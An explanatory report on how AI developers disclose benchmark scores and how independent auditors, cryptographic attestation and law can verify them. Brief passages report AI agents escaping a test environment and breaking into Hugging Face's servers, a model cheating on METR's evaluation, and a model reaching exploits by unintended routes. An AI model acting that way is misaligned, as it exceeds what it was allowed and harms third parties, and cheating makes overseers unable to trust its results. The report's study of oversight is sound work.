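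### A disclosure for one of Astra's scores

OpenAI claimed that Astra "achieved substantially higher arbitrary code-execution rates" than GPT-5.6 Sol on recent browser vulnerabilities. Arbitrary code execution means that an attacker can run any program on the target machine. As evidence, OpenAI reported scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench (June–August 2026), a test it built. The table lists what a full disclosure would contain and how much of it appears in the launch post's text, score table and footnotes. Some of the missing details may be in other documents.

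| Item | Published | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Names of both models, and which products use this version of Sol | Exact version of Astra, and whether safeguards were off for this test |
| Test items | 20 high-severity flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, across 13 Chrome releases | A list of the flaws, or one worked example |
| Harness and prompts | Nothing beyond the turn limit | Prompts, tools, memory and internet access |
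| Effort and limits | Best score at any effort, with a limit of 300 turns | The effort level behind the 39.0%, and how often Astra hit the limit |
| Attempts | Nothing | Number of attempts per flaw, and how OpenAI combined them |
| Scoring rule | The model must run arbitrary code by exploiting the specified flaw | Whether partial success counts |
| Grader | Nothing | How OpenAI confirmed that an exploit worked |
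| Uncertainty | Number of flaws | Standard error, and results for each flaw |
| Baselines | Sol's score, and a warning that 100% may be impossible | Rival models, human experts and the highest achievable score |
| Contamination | Dates of the flaws | Astra's training cutoff, and whether it could look up the flaws online |
| Cheating | Nothing about this test | Whether anyone read the transcripts, and how many successes they rejected |
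| Results left out | Sol's score of 11.5% when it hit fewer limits | Results from any other runs |
| Revisions | Nothing | A dated note of each change to Sol's score, which changed twice in two days |
| Conflicts of interest | That the test is internal | Whether anyone outside OpenAI checked it |

OpenAI published more about this test than about most of its internal ones. The footnote on Sol's turn limit is especially helpful because it weakens the comparison OpenAI was advertising. These details are enough to support the claim that Astra is better than Sol, but not enough to repeat the test or to judge how dangerous Astra is.

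Readers can't determine the number of attempts per flaw from the three published scores. If each attempt either succeeds or fails, one attempt at each of the 20 flaws would produce scores in multiples of 5%, and none of the three is a multiple of 5%. If both models also had the same number of attempts, the smallest number that fits all three scores is ten per flaw. Astra would then have succeeded in 78 of 200 attempts, and Sol in 11, or 23 with fewer limits. Partial credit could also explain the scores, so ten is only a guess.

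Even if the guess is right, the 78 successes could be spread across the 20 flaws in very different ways. Astra might exploit about eight of them nearly every time and the other twelve never. Or it might have a 39% chance with each, in which case an attacker who tried any one flaw ten times would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.61¹⁰). The company could show which is the case by publishing the success rate for each flaw, without describing the flaws.

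OpenAI reports that Astra discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test, which is meant to measure whether a model can exploit a specified flaw. On CVE-Bench, CAISI treated success through an unintended route as cheating. OpenAI could defensibly count such runs as successes or failures, but readers also need to know which it chose. If it counted them as successes, the 39.0% slightly overstates Astra's skill at the intended task. If it counted them as failures, the score leaves out what may be the more alarming ability.

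OpenAI has good reason not to publish working exploits, but most of the missing entries are unrelated to them and would fit on a single page.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Companies may see their harnesses and prompts as trade secrets, since competitors could copy whatever raised the score. This is a fair concern about an unusual harness, but it doesn't apply to the number of attempts, the scoring rule or the standard error. Many prompts also contain little worth hiding. For example, OpenAI published the extra message it gave Astra on FrontierCode, and it is mostly a request for tidy code. If a score depends on a secret harness that customers can't use, the company can keep the harness secret but should state that the score is for the model and harness together.

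Publishing test questions can ruin a test, but one sample question does little harm, and Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one, particularly for private tests. ISED suggests withholding a large share of the questions. Publishing how the questions were written is even safer, as Esposito and Zhang argued.

A company that keeps its test questions private still needs to report on contamination. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways answers can reach a model, and secrecy prevents only direct leaks of the questions. The model may also have practiced on similar questions, or it may find answers during the test. Its training data may include the source a question was based on, such as a published medical case, or a question may ask for a prediction whose outcome was known before training ended. Angulo and colleagues' disclosure form therefore has a separate entry for each way, and a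 company may answer "unknown" if it gives the reason. This is sensible, because requiring a yes or no would encourage guessing.

Some details of weapons and hacking tests could help criminals. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. ISED similarly separates what evaluators should tell the public, trusted institutions and the model's developer. The public then has to trust the institution, which is worse than being able to check the details itself but better than having only the company's word. The need to withhold details about a pathogen also doesn't justify withholding the number of questions in the test.

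The effort that disclosure takes is a more serious objection than it looks. Staff often write these reports under pressure to launch, and Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators haven't widely adopted forms that they must fill in by hand. But most of the items in the table at the start of this section are already in the company's records when a test ends, because somebody had to choose the harness, the limits and the number of attempts. Software could export them automatically. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for the rest, and calculating a standard error takes minutes.

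Other items are expensive to produce because they require recruiting human experts for a baseline or running a long agent test under several conditions. A company could reasonably reserve these for its most important claims, as long as it makes clear which results come from a single run. Replacing leaked questions is also expensive, and in Esposito and Zhang's economic model, private test owners spend too little on it because they pay the full cost of new questions but share the benefit with everyone who relies on the scores.

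A complete disclosure for every score could make system cards too long to use, and Anthropic's already run to hundreds of pages. A company could instead publish a short summary and attach a standard record to each score. Evaluation Cards take this approach. Their default view explains the main caveats in plain language, and researchers can switch to one that lists every setting. In interviews, people generally liked the cards, but only a dozen took part, and a systematic usability study is still to come. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, recommends measuring both how well readers understand a report and how much effort it takes to write. Those measures would be a better guide to length than the number of fields.

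### What disclosure cannot prove

STREAM rates only the quality of the reporting, so a report could meet every criterion even if the test it describes is so easy that it would miss danger.

The description could also be false. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated its diesel emissions data and that Merck obscured worrying evidence about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A company willing to deceive in this way could fill in every field of a disclosure form with false information. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that their own form makes it obvious when a claim is missing but does not prevent a company from making a false one.

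Disclosing details makes lying riskier. A false score has to be consistent with the reported number of questions and attempts, and outsiders can rerun any part of the test that is public. Employees who know what happened can also point to a specific false statement, which is harder when the company has made only vague ones.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If a company says it left out three results, readers can't tell whether it also left out a fourth. The company could reduce this doubt by preregistering its tests, which means publishing a dated plan of what it will run and how it will interpret the results. In Reuel and colleagues' database, no benchmark had a link to such a plan. A company could still have run private trials before preregistering, and only someone with access to its internal records could look for those.

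## What independent auditors can and cannot verify

An audit is a third party's verification of a developer's claims against evidence, including evidence that the public can't see. Most outside checks of AI models fall short of this because the checkers see only what the model produces. Suppose a company says that its new model scored 80% on a coding benchmark. How much of that an outsider can confirm depends on access:

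| Outside checker | What it sees | What it can confirm | What it takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester using the public API, such as Artificial Analysis | The product that customers get | The released model scores about 80% in a stated setup | Which version the company tested, and how often |
| Benchmark owner with hidden questions, such as ARC Prize | The same product, plus the questions and answers | The model does about as well on questions it is unlikely to have seen | The same |
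| Evaluator with access before release, such as METR | Versions without safeguards, and often the model's private reasoning | What the model can do when filters don't interfere, and whether it cheated | Scores and background information from the company |
| Government institute, such as AISI or CAISI | Much the same, sometimes with internal documents | The same, plus dangerous abilities that take classified knowledge to test | Most of what happened inside the company |
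| Auditor with internal records | Logs, unpublished results and staff | Whether 80% was the only result or the best of ten | That the records are complete and honest |

One organisation can play several of these roles. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness and written answers to a questionnaire. This access was enough for METR to catch the cheating that spoiled its time-horizon estimate. But the other benchmark scores METR then relied on came from OpenAI, and METR couldn't check them against OpenAI's records.

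### Anthropic's claim about the speed of its research

METR had much deeper access at Anthropic later in 2026, and the results show what internal records can add. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

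Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause, as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public sentence left out the company's own doubts, though it was not false. Nobody could have discovered the omission by testing the model.

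METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Progress on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark results had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below two.

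The analysis also required judgement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Even so, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the project or see the unredacted report.

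Readers have to take METR's word for much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are.

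### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for audits of this kind. It defines a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information for both parts. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

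Audits can differ enormously in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves:

| Level | Access | What the audit can detect | What could still escape it | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with several model versions through an API, safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed training, and any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots done |
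| AAL-2, moderate | Months with partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, and staff in several departments | Negligence, and cherry-picking of favourable results | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years with full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
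| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The first two levels differ mainly in what the auditor relies on. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers directly. Only the top two levels seriously address the possibility that the company is lying.

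Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, and their dates for reaching those two levels assumed large investments starting soon. METR's work at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length, interviews and use of internal data, but it focused on one question, and METR had incomplete access to the models. So a version of AAL-2 seems feasible now for a narrow claim. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November will test whether it works at a second company.

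Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all benefit from more demand for audits, and it counts an earlier METR review among the first AAL-1 audits. Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a field where so few people have done the work.

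An audit at any of the lower levels can mislead even if it is accurate about what it examined. The auditor may study a company's safest model while a riskier one runs internally, or the company may change a filter the week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to state the model version and settings it covers, and to expire when those change. The same rule would be just as useful for benchmark scores.

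### How far auditing carries over to performance claims

Brundage and colleagues wrote about safety and security. Their four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Unreliable performance counts as a risk when it causes harm, so an audit might cover a false claim about a medical assistant but would not cover an exaggerated maths score.

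The audit methods suit capability claims better than the audit scope does. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, looks for cherry-picking, and compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to check that they are the same. These checks would have helped with Llama 4 and o3, where each company had tested one version of its model and released another. An AAL-1 audit would add much less. It costs several hundred thousand dollars, and the auditor would mostly test the model through an API, as independent testers already do, and would still rely on the company's account of its own runs.

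An auditor of a launch table wouldn't need to check every row. Suppose a table has 40 scores, of which 4 are misleading, and the auditor picks rows at random after publication. If the auditor investigates k rows, the chance of finding at least one of the four is:

P = 1 − C(40 − k, 4)/C(40, 4)

An auditor who checks 5 rows chosen at random has a 43% chance of catching a misleading score, and checking 10 raises that to 70%. That could be enough to deter a company that cares about its reputation. The auditor has to choose the rows at random because a company that picks them will pick good ones.

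Internal records are more useful for checking an advertised strength than for checking a claim that a model can't do something dangerous. Auditors can test the second kind of claim themselves, and they sometimes get more out of the model than the company did. An advertised strength may depend on which runs the company chose to report, and auditors can't see the discarded runs without those records.

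No one is willing to pay for audits of performance claims. A million-dollar audit is easier to justify for a weapons risk than for a three-point lead on a coding test. Investors and large buyers have the most to gain from these audits, and a government agency could ask for audited scores when it buys AI systems.

### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members use outside assessors, and it explicitly excludes general performance evaluations. It separates three jobs:

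- Confirmation: the assessor checks the developer's own work by rerunning tests, reviewing their design, or examining whether the evidence supports the conclusion.
- Robustness: the assessor tests the same claim with methods of its own.
- Supplementation: the assessor supplies expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

Companies can describe all three as "external testing", but supplementation doesn't check the company's work at all. Rerunning and reviewing also catch different mistakes. A rerun can expose a bug in the original code or an unexpected sensitivity to the prompt. A design review won't reveal that the code crashed halfway through, but it can show that a "bioweapons" test measures ordinary microbiology.

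The Forum acknowledges obstacles to rerunning tests, including cost, the need for complete documentation and the secrecy of some methods. It also says few organisations can do rigorous assessments securely.

Brundage and colleagues agree with the Forum that assessors are in short supply but disagree about who should be in charge. In the Forum's account, the developer decides when an assessment would be useful and how deep it should go, and light confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the inquiry if they find something worrying. They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without a good reason.

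The developers are right that a full audit of every minor model would waste scarce experts' time. But a company that controls the timing of an audit can arrange for the assessor to finish after the launch, and one that controls the depth can keep the assessor away from its weakest evidence. The Forum's approach works well for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, though it gives much less assurance to someone who suspects the company of hiding them.

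### Who pays, who chooses and who approves publication

Auditors can be lenient with a company for reasons other than a fee. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the 2026 assessment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, and METR says other companies have also provided access and tokens. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may worry about losing future work or access even when payment doesn't depend on the result.

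METR's record offers some reassurance. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR's staff eleven weeks of access. Other companies may not be as tolerant of criticism.

The terms of publication vary more than the word "independent" suggests:

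| Assessment | What the company controlled | What the assessor could still tell readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval of the post, and any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information | Anything that depended only on information that is now public |
| METR at Anthropic | Redaction of non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
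| Transluce at OpenAI | Choice of embedded staff, access, redactions, and all results on models used only inside the company | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Redactions, and the use of anything learned only from employees | How redactions affected the conclusions, and whether OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement |

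METR was unusually open about the first of these. It evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that this review was only for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block some of those conclusions, so METR wrote that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

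METR's published conclusions are probably what it believed, because it says so and had a reputation to lose. But if a company can block a damaging conclusion, the absence of one in a published report is weaker evidence that the assessor found nothing damaging. A right to disclose that redactions affected the findings, which METR had at Anthropic, solves much of this problem while placing little burden on the company.

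Redactions don't always matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The study of research speed was harder to publish because its evidence was commercially valuable.

Companies may also want time to fix findings before they become public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include such a period. This delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less so for a misleading benchmark score, because customers may be relying on it in the meantime.

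The newest arrangements put assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks of access from early December to study OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete, unredacted findings, so people outside management will see material that the public can't.

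These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

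Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but agreed that it didn't meet Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The Forum's term for such work is supplementation. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

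Financial auditing has rules for some of these conflicts, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to adopt similar ones. They include waiting periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits, public registers of financial ties, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. In other fields, the usual limit is 10% or 15% of annual fees. That might be too strict for AI auditors, because there are few frontier companies to audit.

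### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An auditor with internal access depends on employees to explain the records and point out what is missing. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely they can do so.

OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

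OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It hasn't published the specific reasons for them.

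The three researchers gave a different account in a joint letter and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press.

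The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss the details. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or narrow outside access. OpenAI still works with METR, which is one of the four embedded assessors. It is harder to judge whether outside access has narrowed, because OpenAI hadn't previously offered embedded access to compare with.

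Whatever the true reason for the dismissal, employees may conclude that their colleague was fired for talking to an auditor. If they don't know which conversation led to it, they have a reason to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing rules on what staff may tell assessors and protecting those who follow them. Apollo's terms partly do the opposite, because they require the assessors to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI hasn't approved.

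### When the audit itself is wrong

Auditors write software too, and it can contain bugs. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, studied a common way to check a benchmark's validity. The auditor edits the questions and sees how the score responds. It should change when the meaning changes and stay about the same when only the wording or layout does. One way to summarise the results is a ratio:

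R = change in score from new meaning/largest change from new wording or layout

If the denominator is less than 0.01, the formula uses 0.01 instead. Suppose changing a question's meaning shifts the score by 0.20 and changing only its wording shifts it by 0.10, so R is 2. If a bug then stops the reworded questions from reaching the model, the measured effect of rewording falls to zero and R rises to 20, which makes the benchmark look excellent.

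Li and colleagues hit this bug while auditing five safety benchmarks with two small open models. On two of the benchmarks, their changes to the answer labels reached the scoring code for none of the questions. An earlier check had missed this because it looked at a different file. They describe four other kinds of failure:

- The software that extracted answers could read only 44% of one model's replies on one test and counted the rest as wrong.
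- Some scoring code didn't follow the benchmark's own rules. Li and colleagues introduced one such error while repairing the first bug.
- A faulty calculation of uncertainty treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated, which made the intervals too wide.
- The ratio was unsuitable for BBQ, the social-bias test, because a fair model shouldn't change its behaviour when the question swaps one social group for another. A low ratio there could mean a bad test or a fair model.

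None of these would be visible in the final numbers. Li and colleagues propose six checks before anyone relies on such an audit, including proof that each edit reached the scorer and an inspection of the raw output after every repair. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could pass all six, because the team hadn't yet implemented two of the checks.

This one small audit of the researchers' own code shows that competent people can make several such mistakes in one project, but not how often other audits fail. An auditor's report should therefore meet the same disclosure standard as a developer's. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to document their work well enough for someone else to repeat it, but redactions make that difficult. For example, outside researchers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's estimate for Anthropic, so they would be unlikely to find an error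 in how METR handled it.

### Cryptographic proof that a test happened as described

Cryptography could replace some of this trust. The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A verifiable test might work as follows:

1. The company publishes hashes of the model's weights and the harness, and the benchmark owner publishes a hash of the questions.
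2. They load all three into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that the machine's owner can't read or alter.
3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement, called an attestation, listing the hashes of what it loaded and the result.
4. Anyone can check the signature against the chipmaker's public key.

If the enclave is secure, this proves that a particular model gave a particular result on particular questions, and neither side has to reveal its secrets. It doesn't prove that the questions were good, that the model hadn't seen them in training, or that the company ran the test only once. A log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before would expose a deleted run, but the company could do its practice runs on a machine that keeps no such log. To rule that out, an auditor would have to account for all of the company's computing power, which is partly why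 AAL-4 is so demanding.

Customers would also need to know that the tested weights are the ones used to answer their requests, which would require the product's servers to produce attestations as well.

The technology is at an early stage for this purpose. Brundage and colleagues report that the software group OpenMined has tested a system of this kind with Anthropic and AISI, using enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty techniques for monitoring and controlling AI models in use, some of which would help to verify what a company is running. The underlying technology for fifteen was already in commercial production. However, Ansari found that these are ready only if the company running the model cooperates, since a dishonest one might subvert the attestation or lie about which model it is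 using. Most of the ratings come from one person. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

Enclaves may therefore be most useful at first between parties that trust each other fairly well but have secrets to protect. ARC Prize, for example, could test a company's model on its semi-private games without the company seeing the games or handing over the model.

### Financial audits and crash tests

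People who propose AI audits often compare them to financial audits, and the comparison holds in some important ways. Accountants have shown that outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive records, keep them confidential and publish a conclusion that strangers rely on. They also distinguish finding mistakes from finding fraud, which is roughly the difference between the lower and higher AALs.

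Financial auditing has also had well-known failures. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. After Enron, the United States created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI. They also warn of an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud when the auditor has promised much less.

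Auditing a capability claim differs from auditing financial accounts in what there is to check. Accountants have agreed rules for measuring revenue, and an auditor can often confirm a cash balance with the bank. There is no agreed rule for measuring "coding ability", and for a private test there may be no outside party whose records could confirm the result. Financial accounts also cover a year that has ended, whereas a company can change its model the day after the auditor signs.

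For performance claims, Euro NCAP may be a better model. This European programme, backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, crash-tests new cars and rates their safety out of five stars. Its testers can crash the cars themselves, so they don't need carmakers' internal records. Benchmark owners and independent testers do something similar for AI, and buyers can use their results more easily than a long audit report.

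But hardly anyone disputes what a crash test measures, and a car's structure stays the same after the sale. Publishing the test procedure also does less harm. A carmaker that studies the test and strengthens the car's frame makes the car safer in many real crashes, even if it concentrates on the types that earn stars. A developer whose model memorises a benchmark's answers improves only the score, so an AI equivalent of Euro NCAP would have to keep writing new tests and keep them secret.

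## What the law requires of capability claims

Most companies don't let auditors see the records behind their benchmark scores, but two bodies of law limit what those companies can say. Advertising and securities law protects buyers and investors from misleading claims about any product, including AI. AI safety law is newer and covers how developers test for serious dangers and report what they find. A coding score in a launch post normally falls under advertising law, not AI safety law.

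### The reasonable-basis rule

The FTC, the US agency that polices advertising, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Its policy statement on this dates from the 1980s. A company that lacks this basis when it makes the claim breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true, although the FTC often declines to bring a case if later evidence proves it.

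The evidence a company needs depends on what it claims. If an advertisement mentions tests, the company must have at least the proof it advertises, so OpenAI can state that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 only if a real run produced that score. If the advertisement mentions no evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. Expert opinion gives limited guidance on AI benchmarks, because NIST found in January that consistent practices were only starting to emerge. Claims about health benefits or safety features need scientific evidence, according to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*. A developer that advertises a safe medical assistant would therefore face a stricter standard than one that advertises a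 maths score.

Companies also need evidence for what an advertisement implies. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, for example, could imply that both models used the same harness. It is unclear whether the footnote about the harness would satisfy the FTC.

The rule covers only objective claims, so a company probably takes less legal risk by calling its model "the world's most intelligent" than by publishing a specific number, even though a careful reader would prefer the number. Companies must have evidence for their objective claims, but the rule doesn't require them to publish it. The FTC asks for the evidence privately and rarely reveals an investigation before it ends.

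### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Until about June 2024, an Arizona company called Workado advertised that its tool could tell with 98% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the FTC traced the number to students in Norway who had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it was 98.3% accurate on academic text.

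Workado sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing but never tested it on any. The students had tested the model on non-academic text, where its best overall accuracy was 74.5% and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it contrasted the advertised 98% with an accuracy rate of 53% in "independent testing". But the 98.3% is the share of all texts that the model classified correctly, while the 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that it caught. The figure to compare with 98.3% is 74.5%. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have classified about 95.8% of the human texts correctly, since (95.8 + 53.2)/2 = 74.5. Such a detector misses nearly half of AI writing but seldom mistakes human writing for AI writing. The model's own developers ran the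 tests, so the testing was independent only of Workado.

The FTC still had a good case, since 74.5% is far below 98.3%. Workado made an error of construct validity by advertising a real score on one kind of text as if it applied to another.

Workado settled, and the FTC later finalized the order. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains the terms. Workado must have and keep competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detection products work. It must also describe the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making the claim. The order generally lasts 20 years.

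The web-page requirement would do a lot of good if it applied to benchmark scores, but it covers only Workado's products that detect AI-generated or AI-altered content. The case was also slow. The FTC announced it about ten months after the advertisements stopped, but a launch score probably has most of its influence in the first few weeks.

### Claims to investors

US securities law bans false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used it against "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI does. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system eliminated human order-taking, but the SEC found that most orders needed human help.

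Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that people did the work and that the true automation rate was effectively zero.

An inflated benchmark score would be harder to prosecute. A company that runs a test ten times and publishes only the best result has a record of a real run with that score. The SEC would have to show that leaving out the other nine runs misled investors, and that the difference was large enough to matter to them. The Workado, Presto and Nate cases did not involve benchmark scores from a model launch, so it is uncertain how either agency would treat such a score.

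### What AI safety laws require

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Evaluation results | Outside evaluators | False statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and fines possible since August 2026 | Developer documents its tests and results for regulators | European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
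| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Detailed report to the EU's AI Office on tests for systemic risk | Required, with exceptions | Left to the Act |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Developer states how far they were involved | Banned if about catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's own safety framework |
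| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Same as California, in machine-readable form | Yearly audit of compliance | Same as California |

California's main provisions, in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, require companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop the largest models to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a model. They can do so in the system card, and can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why. The law doesn't set a length for the summary or require it to include the number of attempts, the harness or the standard error, which voluntary reporting standards ask for. A developer can also comply by stating that no outside evaluators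 took part.

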